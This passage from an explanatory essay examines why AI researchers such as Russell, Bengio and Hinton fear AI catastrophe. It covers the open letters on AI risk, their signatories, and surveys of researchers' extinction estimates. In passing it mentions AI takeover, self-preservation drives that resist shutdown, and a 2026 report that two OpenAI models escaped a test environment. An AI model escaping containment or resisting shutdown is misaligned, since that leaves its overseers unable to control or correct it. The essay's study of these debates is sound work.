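Russell's general moral outlook is closer to longtermism than Hinton's. He finds it hard to argue against judging actions by their consequences, and he wants machines to take everyone's preferences into account. He cites Greaves, MacAskill and Toby Ord, and credits Ord with comments on a draft. So he knew several of the people who developed longtermism and was familiar with many of their ideas, but he didn't use the number of future lives to explain why AI is dangerous.

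He may have avoided the subject because he was writing for the general public. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) observes that he starts with familiar problems, such as self-driving cars and biased algorithms, and turns to the far future "only when absolutely necessary". The far future here means superintelligent machines, not people born thousands of years from now. Russell uses "long-term" in a similar way. His lecture, reported in Krakovna's *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015), was about the future of the technology and its risk to the human race.

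Russell had earlier spoken to a more sympathetic audience, GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism that was investigating the social effects of AI. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said that AI's potential benefits were enormous but that reckless deployment would lose all of them. He compared AI to nuclear power, which society will tolerate only if it seems safe. He also discussed autonomous weapons and the difficulty of teaching a machine what people value. The notes don't mention the number of future lives.

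They also don't mention longtermism or effective altruism, and neither does Russell in the Carnegie Council interview or his answer for the Future of Life Institute. He takes no position on either in *Human Compatible*. His reasons for fearing AI catastrophe don't depend on longtermism, but he hasn't said that he rejects it.

### Russian roulette

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). According to NDTV, he also warned of AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage".

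Russell complains that a few companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone else's lives. The potential victims are people alive now, and he objects to their being put at risk without their agreement, as well as to the number who could die. A contractualist could make the same complaint on behalf of any one of them.

Russell had applied this principle to much smaller risks. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said about 1.2 million people a year die in car accidents, and that cutting this by a factor of ten would be "a great thing to do". Even so, he asked whether it was fair for companies to test self-driving cars on the public "without their consent", killing a few people along the way. Someone who only counted lives would accept the tests if they saved far more people than they killed.

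Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing but can't alone. Investors would not allow it, according to Gairola's *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human Being'* (2026). He therefore wants governments to "pull the brakes", in the words of Courthouse News. This is a tougher position than he took in 2019, when he thought researchers and governments were very unlikely to end progress in AI.

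### Weapons that work as intended

Russell has also spent years campaigning against lethal autonomous weapons, which find and kill people without a human operator choosing each target. His main objection is that they are scalable, because a single person could launch millions of them, while an army with rifles needs a soldier for each one. He told the Carnegie Council that the weapons could in principle kill a billion people if they could find them all. They would also leave no radioactive crater, so an invader could kill one ethnic group and occupy its land.

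Russell prefers to keep his worry about autonomous weapons separate from his worry about loss of control. The weapons don't need to be very intelligent, and their owners generally want them to follow instructions. A billion deaths would leave more than seven billion people alive, so a strong longtermist would have much less reason to worry about these weapons than about extinction. Russell helped present the case against them to the White House and the United Nations, and tried for years to get AAAI, a leading professional association for AI researchers, to oppose them.

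His Daedalus essay lists other harms, including surveillance, disinformation, political manipulation, inequality and bias. He leaves most of these to other contributors and concentrates on general-purpose AI. Critics such as Mitchell might still dislike this choice, but *Human Compatible* has a chapter on misuse, where he discusses how biased data can lead machines to treat minorities unfairly.

Worry about rogue AI can make it harder to explain the danger of autonomous weapons. At a 2016 meeting that Russell attended at West Point, the US military academy, a senior defence official said he had listened carefully to the arguments against such weapons. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the official's experts had assured him that there was no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell had been warning about weapons that would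 do exactly what their owners wanted, so he decided that the campaign needed a short film to explain this.

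## Open letters on AI and why people signed them

Bengio and Russell have signed three well-known public statements about AI, and Hinton has signed two. Tens of thousands of other people, including computer scientists, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry, have signed at least one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large risks from powerful technologies, published the first and third statements. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI, published the second.

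| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Author | FLI staff, who consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits | CAIS | FLI |
| Demand | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
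| Main harms listed | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | Extinction | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks, extinction |
| Reason why extinction would be bad | None (the main text doesn't mention extinction) | None | None |

### The wording of the three texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argues for a pause largely through four questions. Should people let machines spread propaganda, should they automate every job, should they develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and should they risk losing control of civilisation? FLI clearly expected readers to answer no, but left them to supply the reasons. A translator might answer no because she would lose her job, and a longtermist because trillions of future people might never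 live. The question about replacement comes closest to a continuation reason, since someone who objects to replacement presumably wants humanity to carry on.

Gebru criticized Bengio for signing this letter, which cites Bostrom. The citation is in a footnote listing twelve works on the risks of AI, including the "stochastic parrots" paper that Gebru co-wrote. Since the letter cites both Bostrom and Gebru, a citation alone doesn't show that the signatories shared Bostrom's ideology. Another footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics as examples of technologies that society has paused because of their potentially catastrophic effects. A footnote can't settle where FLI's ideas came from, but admirers of eugenics would be unlikely to include it in this list.

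The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence of 22 words begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble was more than twice as long. In it, CAIS explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

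David Krueger, who initiated the statement, told Canadian MPs that he learned about neural networks from Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and was already concerned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. He went to study under Bengio partly to find out what the experts thought. He hoped they would have good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about the risk. For most of his time in the field, he said, extinction was a taboo subject, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

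Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was also kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks and what to do about them. He said that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests how seriously governments should take extinction, but not what would be lost. Covid-19 killed millions of people but left more than 99% of humanity alive. Someone who considers only people alive now could reasonably put extinction on the same list as such a pandemic, though at the top. A strong longtermist would put extinction in a separate category, and so might find the sentence too mild but could still sign it.

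The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a demand of about the same length, with a paragraph of context that lists harms. The list begins with the loss of work, power, freedom and dignity and ends with possible extinction, introduced by the word "even". Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that FLI also wrote and circulated this statement.

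Its demand for "strong public buy-in" is the part that fits least well with the critics' account of where these fears come from. Only living people can give or refuse their support. If superintelligence could bring trillions of happy lives into existence, someone who cared mainly about those lives would have to explain why the present public should be able to block it. A longtermist could have a practical explanation, for instance that developers who need public support will take more care. But the condition makes more immediate sense to someone who thinks, as Russell does, that companies shouldn't gamble with people's lives without their consent.

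FLI would allow superintelligence once both conditions are met, so signing doesn't show that someone would be content never to build it. Being content never to build it would be stronger evidence against a TESCREAL motive than signing is.

### Which companies signed

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, but the pause letter had few signatures from the leading AI labs, as Roose noted. This is roughly what we would expect if Loi and colleagues are right that companies welcome warnings that require them to give up little. A six-month pause would have delayed their products, whereas the extinction statement didn't commit them to anything.

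The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained the companies' behaviour differently. Its staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they believed the labs would like a pause but might feel forced by competition to continue. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows that the executives' fear was insincere.

The organisers also wanted measures that companies might resist. In its letter, FLI called for liability for harm caused by AI, independent audits and new regulators. The Center for AI Safety left such measures out of the one-sentence extinction statement that the executives signed. A week later, it said it supported several proposals from AI ethics researchers, including the AI Now Institute's call for developers to be legally liable for harms ranging from copyright infringement to chemical weapons.

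### What early signatories of the pause letter told two students

The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, according to FLI. Apart from the people FLI had consulted, the signatories did not help write it and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. That spring, two MIT students asked some of them why they had signed.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the students Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They also wrote two questionnaires for people who didn't have time for a half-hour interview. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All the contributors approved the way the students presented their views.

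Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe anyone who signed had expected one. A large majority also didn't believe the letter's more apocalyptic scenarios. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

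They signed anyway because they all thought companies were developing AI too fast, and because the letter would attract attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy for the letter to draw attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

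### The worries they named

Many of the signatories' worries arose because nobody fully understands how the largest models work. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does), thought AI developers had ignored ordinary engineering practice, in which civil engineers don't test a new kind of bridge on the public. Winfield asked people to imagine running a railway on the motto "Move fast and break things".

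Barto also described Russell's King Midas problem and credited the point to Norbert Wiener. He is a clear example of an AI researcher who worried about misdirected machines and cited a source outside the TESCREAL movements.

Several signatories considered misinformation among the most urgent worries. Barto expected propagandists to use language models to manipulate politics, and Vardi thought algorithms designed to maximise profit had already left people living in different realities. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, feared that people would eventually believe only what they heard face to face. Others worried about users' attachment to chatbots. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, objected to companies presenting ChatGPT as a "coach". He argued that people form strong bonds with coaches, and that an AI could hurt their feelings or damage their relationships without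 anyone intending it.

The signatories also expected criminals and governments to misuse AI. Vardi predicted more phishing emails, and more convincing ones. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described a fraud in which criminals clone a person's voice from a short recording, then pretend to have kidnapped that person and demand a ransom. He also feared that someone could use AI to make toxic chemicals that might kill large numbers of people. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who studies machine learning, was most worried about countries using AI in war and racing each other to get the best systems.

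Most interviewees mentioned jobs. Samuel Tenka, a PhD student who writes and does mathematics, felt "vaguely threatened". Perilli, who had spent years working on automation, said that for the first time he felt a tangible risk to employment. Rosman thought mass unemployment could lead to violence, because many people would no longer have a stake in their society's success. Reiner wondered whether people who let machines do more and more of their thinking would end up like the passengers in *WALL-E*, a film Russell uses to make the same point.

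Several signatories raised concerns that Gebru and Torres could easily share. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest countries, and Winfield complained that they were making vast profits from publicly funded research. Struckman and Kupiec use the term "AI colonialism" for the exploitation of cheap labour and the spread of one culture's values through AI. Winfield was angry that workers in Kenya who checked posts for Meta, Facebook's owner, looked at disturbing material for hours a day without psychological support and earned a tiny fraction of the average Meta employee's pay. Perilli didn't want people all over the world to use an AI shaped by a privileged young white man from a top university.

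Very few mentioned the environment, but Winfield thought it absurd to pursue ever more complex AI during a climate emergency.

A few did share the letter's concern about existential risk. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, worried about it most. He argued that people shouldn't pursue powerful AI if there is even a 1% chance that it will wipe out humankind. Bengio told 80,000 Hours almost exactly the same thing three years later.

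The signatories' hopes were similarly practical. Isola looked forward to new drugs, Rojas to less inequality and better access to education, and the philosopher Steve Petersen to fusion energy and cures for cancer. None of the hopes that Struckman and Kupiec report involves colonising space or creating digital minds. Most of the worries they report are about people alive today, and none depends on how many people might live in the far future.

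### How much the interviews show

Struckman and Kupiec's study is good evidence that the letter attracted people with very different worries, but poor evidence of how common each worry was. It drew on 37 contributions, about one for every 745 signatures on FLI's count, and three quarters of the emails produced nothing. Signatories who felt that journalists had misunderstood them may have been keener to reply, which would exaggerate disagreement with the letter. The sample overrepresented MIT and excluded people who had refused to sign, and the students acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size". They did the work in about three weeks for a university course and mostly summarise opinion with words such as "many", "several" and "a few".

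They also didn't ask why extinction would be bad or how much future generations matter. The questionnaires covered what excited people about AI, what made them nervous, whether AGI was likely within a lifetime, and whether misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use. A longtermist and a parent afraid for their children could both have answered "misaligned AI" for different reasons.

The danger that worries someone most may not be the only one that worries them. Isola told Struckman on 8 May 2023 that weapons worried him most, but he also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which was published three weeks later. Barto signed it too. Although both talked at length about other things in their interviews, it would be wrong to conclude that they dismissed extinction.

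These opinions also date from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was the most powerful model available to the public. Bengio and Hinton both changed their minds after seeing what new systems could do. Some of the 37 may have become more or less worried about extinction since then.

### Agreeing on a demand

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the extinction statement without believing that AI could cause extinction. Two days after the statement's release, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he thought he was agreeing to put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk to take seriously but not panic over. He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and decided that he should learn not to sign group statements.

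A signature is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it doesn't reveal what the signer cares about. It usually shows that someone supports a demand, but Vardi and Baeza-Yates signed a letter they largely disagreed with, because they thought publishing it would help. Schneier supported a demand that he had partly misread. Signatures are still some evidence that the signers think the dangers are real, since people with reputations to protect don't normally sign warnings about dangers they consider imaginary.

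Both the critics and their opponents can find signatories who support their case. The pause letter's signatories included Omohundro, whose idea of self-preservation as a subgoal Russell borrowed, and Nate Soares, then head of the research institute that Yudkowsky had founded. Vardi and Winfield signed it too. The futurist Kurzweil and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben both signed the extinction statement, and it would be misleading to treat either as typical of the signatories.

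Organisers have since used the same approach inside the AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a closed test environment. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says the letter won wide support partly because its writers chose not to spell out the existential threats. Employees could sign without accepting a particular view of the danger or believing that it was time to slow down.

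### The coalition of 2025

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the people who signed the superintelligence statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The signatories included Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. FLI later counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition.

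Some of them gave reasons, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes for FLI:

- The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wants AI that helps cure diseases, and asks whether it also needs to "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising.
- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, thinks superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity", and wants AI that serves dignity and justice.
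- The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks superintelligence would probably break the "operating system" of human civilisation, and prefers tools that help "real people today".
- Walter Kim, an evangelical leader, fears that a careless race would undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering.
- Johnnie Moore, another evangelical leader, calls the creation of superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary".
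- Mark Beall thinks superintelligence without safeguards could be the ultimate form of human hubris, "power without moral restraint".

Gordon-Levitt gives a family reason, though it concerns harm to children rather than their deaths. Harari combines a continuation reason with a present-people reason, and Kim's concern for suffering could cover people at any time. Moore and Beall are harder to classify. All four kinds of reason concern what people could lose, but someone who objects to hubris may think it is wrong to build a superior being even if nobody gets hurt.

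FLI chose these quotations for a press release, so they are not a fair sample. The release also doesn't give Bannon's or Rice's reasons. But even this small selection includes several moral outlooks, and none of the six mentions how many people could live in the future.

Harari, Moore and the actor Stephen Fry all say that superintelligence is unnecessary, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the utopia that Torres describes. But none of them is an AI researcher, and the critics' claim is mainly about people who build AI and people in their field who fear it.

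## What surveys of machine learning researchers show

People choose whether to sign open letters, so the letters can't show how many AI researchers share the signers' worries. Surveys are better for that, though researchers can ignore them too. The two largest surveys seem to conflict. In one, the typical researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similar at 5%. In the other, only about one researcher in thirty named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

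### A 5% chance of extinction

The 5% figure comes from a survey that Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran in October 2023. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered most of them $50 to take part. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working email addresses. They included Bengio, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, and pause letter signatory Benjamin Rosman, but three people can't much affect the median of a sample this large.

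Nearly everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person also got one question about extinction, chosen at random from three.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if people build high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
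| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 10% is the low end of Hinton's usual range.

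The wording that limits the question to the next 100 years is the most useful for learning whose lives are at risk. Greaves and MacAskill's far future starts about a century from now, so a catastrophe within the limit would happen before it begins. Adding the limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, so respondents seem to expect most of the danger in the coming century. They may not expect it to kill people now alive, because few of us would still be living if it came in 2110. But their combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, when most of today's children should be in their twenties or thirties.

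People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher estimates than people asked about extinction from AI in general, and the gap is too big to be due to chance in who got which wording. This is odd because losing control is just one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version. Perhaps the phrase "human inability to control" helped people imagine how a catastrophe might happen, but whatever the reason, the figures are rough.

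About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. Someone can consistently see a 5% risk of extinction and want AI sooner, for example if they expect it to cure cancer and doubt that a delay would make it safer.

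### Ratings of nearer harms

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. These were the five that most people considered worthy of "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- The spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- Manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion (79%)
- Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
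- Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- Worsening economic inequality (71%)

All of these would harm people alive today, and the thirty-year limit excludes the far future. But Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might call something concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and the answers don't show which. An engineered virus could kill far more people than a fake video, but more respondents were concerned about fake information, perhaps because it was already spreading.

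The same difficulty comes up in the questions about Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

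The extinction questions set no date, so they would also have missed the change that alarmed Bengio. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%. Someone who, like Bengio, became alarmed because the date moved closer could have given the same answer before and after.

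### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, thought that asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and had them answer in their own words. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered this question.

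Ananya Karanam, the main coder, sorted the answers into categories with the rest of the team. No single worry dominated. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues describe this as a corrective to the attention that people in AI safety give to "long-term, speculative risks".

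Where existential risk ranks depends partly on how the team divided up the answers. They separately counted worries about alignment and control, such as whether AI will act in people's interests (4.0%), and about disempowerment, the loss of human agency or meaning to automation (1.0%). Bengio, Hinton and Russell would regard all three as closely connected. Together they make up at most 8.4% of answers, or about 312 people. The true figure could be lower because the team could give one answer up to three codes, so an answer about uncontrolled AI wiping out humanity might count under both control and existential risk. At 8.4%, the three together would rank fourth, just behind misinformation.

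But other categories overlap in the same way. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so researchers still worry much more often about how people use AI than about what AI might do on its own. One researcher who wrote about malicious use said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence, but about people deploying "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit. Another person in the same category could have been thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus, which might kill as many people as a rogue AI. The 8.4% is therefore an upper limit for those three categories, but a larger share of respondents may have had mass death in mind.

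About half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This fits Gebru and Torres's observation that enthusiasm and fear both assume AGI is possible, though the respondents who wanted rapid development may not have been the ones who were afraid.

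In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam admits that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The proportion was similar in universities and companies, which Karanam takes as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into the mainstream. It may have, but the UCL team ran its survey only once, so the results can't show a change over time. We would also expect similar proportions if researchers in universities and companies had reached the worry independently.

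Like AI Impacts' respondents, the UCL researchers were mostly positive about AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought it had more benefits than risks, 33% thought they were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Tech Brew also noted that they answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Some may well have changed their minds since.

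### One researcher, two answers

A hypothetical researcher named Inês, who works on medical imaging in Porto, takes part in both surveys. In October 2023 she is asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similar. She has never studied the question but can't rule it out, so she types 5%.

The following June, she gets the email from UCL. Her uncle has just refused a vaccine because of a fake video of a doctor, so she types "fake videos", and the team files her answer under misinformation. She still thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction, but nobody has asked her about it.

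People don't usually decide what worries them most by calculating expected deaths. If Inês did, her greater worry about fake videos would be strange, because a 5% chance of killing everyone now alive means 410 million expected deaths, and fake videos are unlikely to kill nearly that many. But she is 95% sure that AI won't cause extinction and completely sure that a fake video has put her uncle in danger. She may also feel that she can do something about fake videos, whereas she has no idea how to stop a superintelligence.

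Grace and colleagues measured how probable researchers think a catastrophe is, while O'Donovan and colleagues measured how high it ranks among their worries. So the UCL figures don't show that 97% of researchers dismiss existential risk, nor do the AI Impacts figures show that half are deeply worried about it. A researcher's motive for fearing a catastrophe, meaning what she thinks would be lost, is separate from both its probability and its rank among her worries.

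Suppose Inês's colleague Tomás also puts the chance at 5%, but tells UCL that human extinction is his greatest worry. He might be thinking of his baby daughter or of 10<sup>14</sup> future people, and the number and the category would be the same either way. Becoming a longtermist shouldn't change his estimate, because caring more about a catastrophe doesn't make it more likely. It might change his priorities, but so might having a child.

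### The argument over framing

When AI Impacts published its results in January 2024, some AI researchers complained that the questions were slanted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several of them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the professional association AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk and doubted that respondents were doing that.

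Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is a fair criticism of the main wording, but the version that mentioned a cause, human inability to control AI, got higher estimates. More specific questions therefore wouldn't necessarily have produced less alarming results.

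O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Grace and colleagues partly agree, warning that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that small changes in wording can greatly affect the answers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do all *tasks* better than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when they asked about all *occupations*. Nobody knows why the dates are about 70 years apart when the two achievements are so similar.

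AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends asking researchers for guesses anyway. It argues that governments must rely on some view of the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology, and that researchers' guesses are better informed than most. It adds that the survey answers disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. AI Impacts also responds to the charge that mentioning extinction influenced answers throughout the questionnaire, saying that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the word "extinction" appeared.

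UCL's question isn't neutral either, because it assumes the respondent is worried about something and asks for only one worry, which favours whatever comes to mind first. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that respondents will have understood the survey's terms in different ways, and warn against reading too much into the results.

Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Of the framing problems, this one matters most for understanding motives. If AI researchers' 5% estimate fell that far, the expected death toll among people now alive would drop from 410 million to about 410, and anyone still greatly alarmed would probably need a reason based on the far future.

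AI Impacts doubts that this happened in its survey. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about superhuman machines also gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others', although they had presumably come across other unlikely events. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the 5% is right.

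### The argument over who answered

Even good survey questions give misleading results if the wrong people answer them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. It reports how people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a lightly adapted version of AI Impacts' main extinction question. Their average answer before the event began was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The audience wasn't made up of AI researchers and answered more than two years later, which may explain part of the gap, but people who spend an evening hearing about AI killing everyone are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

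Critics suspect that something similar happened to AI Impacts, on a smaller scale. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support work on existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, who criticised Hinton for neglecting present harms, complained that AI Impacts hadn't invited people from the main conferences on AI ethics. She was invited herself, but ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

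AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. It accepts that safety researchers were probably more eager than others to take part, but says there are too few of them to matter. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

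The survey's strongest evidence against biased sampling comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer was also 5%, the same as everyone else's. People who had thought so little about superhuman AI are unlikely to have answered the survey in order to warn the world about it, or to have spent years among effective altruists. However, their answers also make the 5% figure less impressive, since some of them may simply have meant "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

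Grace says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to paying respondents, so that people with no interest in the subject would answer. She told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

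UCL's survey has the weaker sampling. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people whose answers the researchers used were about 4% of those invited. The researchers offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be typical. UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder, funded the work through programmes on responsible AI and digital society, according to *Visions, values, voices (2025)*, the survey's first report. Neither team had an obvious incentive to falsify anything, but each asked about what it already considered important.

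### Tools or agents

If researchers who fear catastrophe cared about different people from those who don't, a survey of why they disagree ought to be a good place to find out. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

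The statements came from an earlier project, in which the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical material. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements.

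Most of the objections were about machines or timing. For example, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, 51% that advanced AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. None of the nine was that extinction wouldn't be so bad, or that people in the distant future don't matter. That is weak evidence about why the sceptics weren't convinced. When they explained their reasons in their own words, their most common replies were not about ethics.

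Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, including many who thought the risks were overstated.

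The only plainly moral statement was that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. Field reports that 57% agreed, and that their answers had little to do with what they thought about the other statements. So the two camps disagreed sharply about what machines will do, but not about this moral question. The safety researchers agreed more strongly than the others, but there were only about ten of them. Agreement doesn't show that someone is a longtermist, since a person can care about a chatbot's feelings and be indifferent to what happens in the year 3000.

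Field also asked about technical terms. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for the shared subgoals, such as staying switched on, that worry Hinton and Russell. And 77% had at most heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

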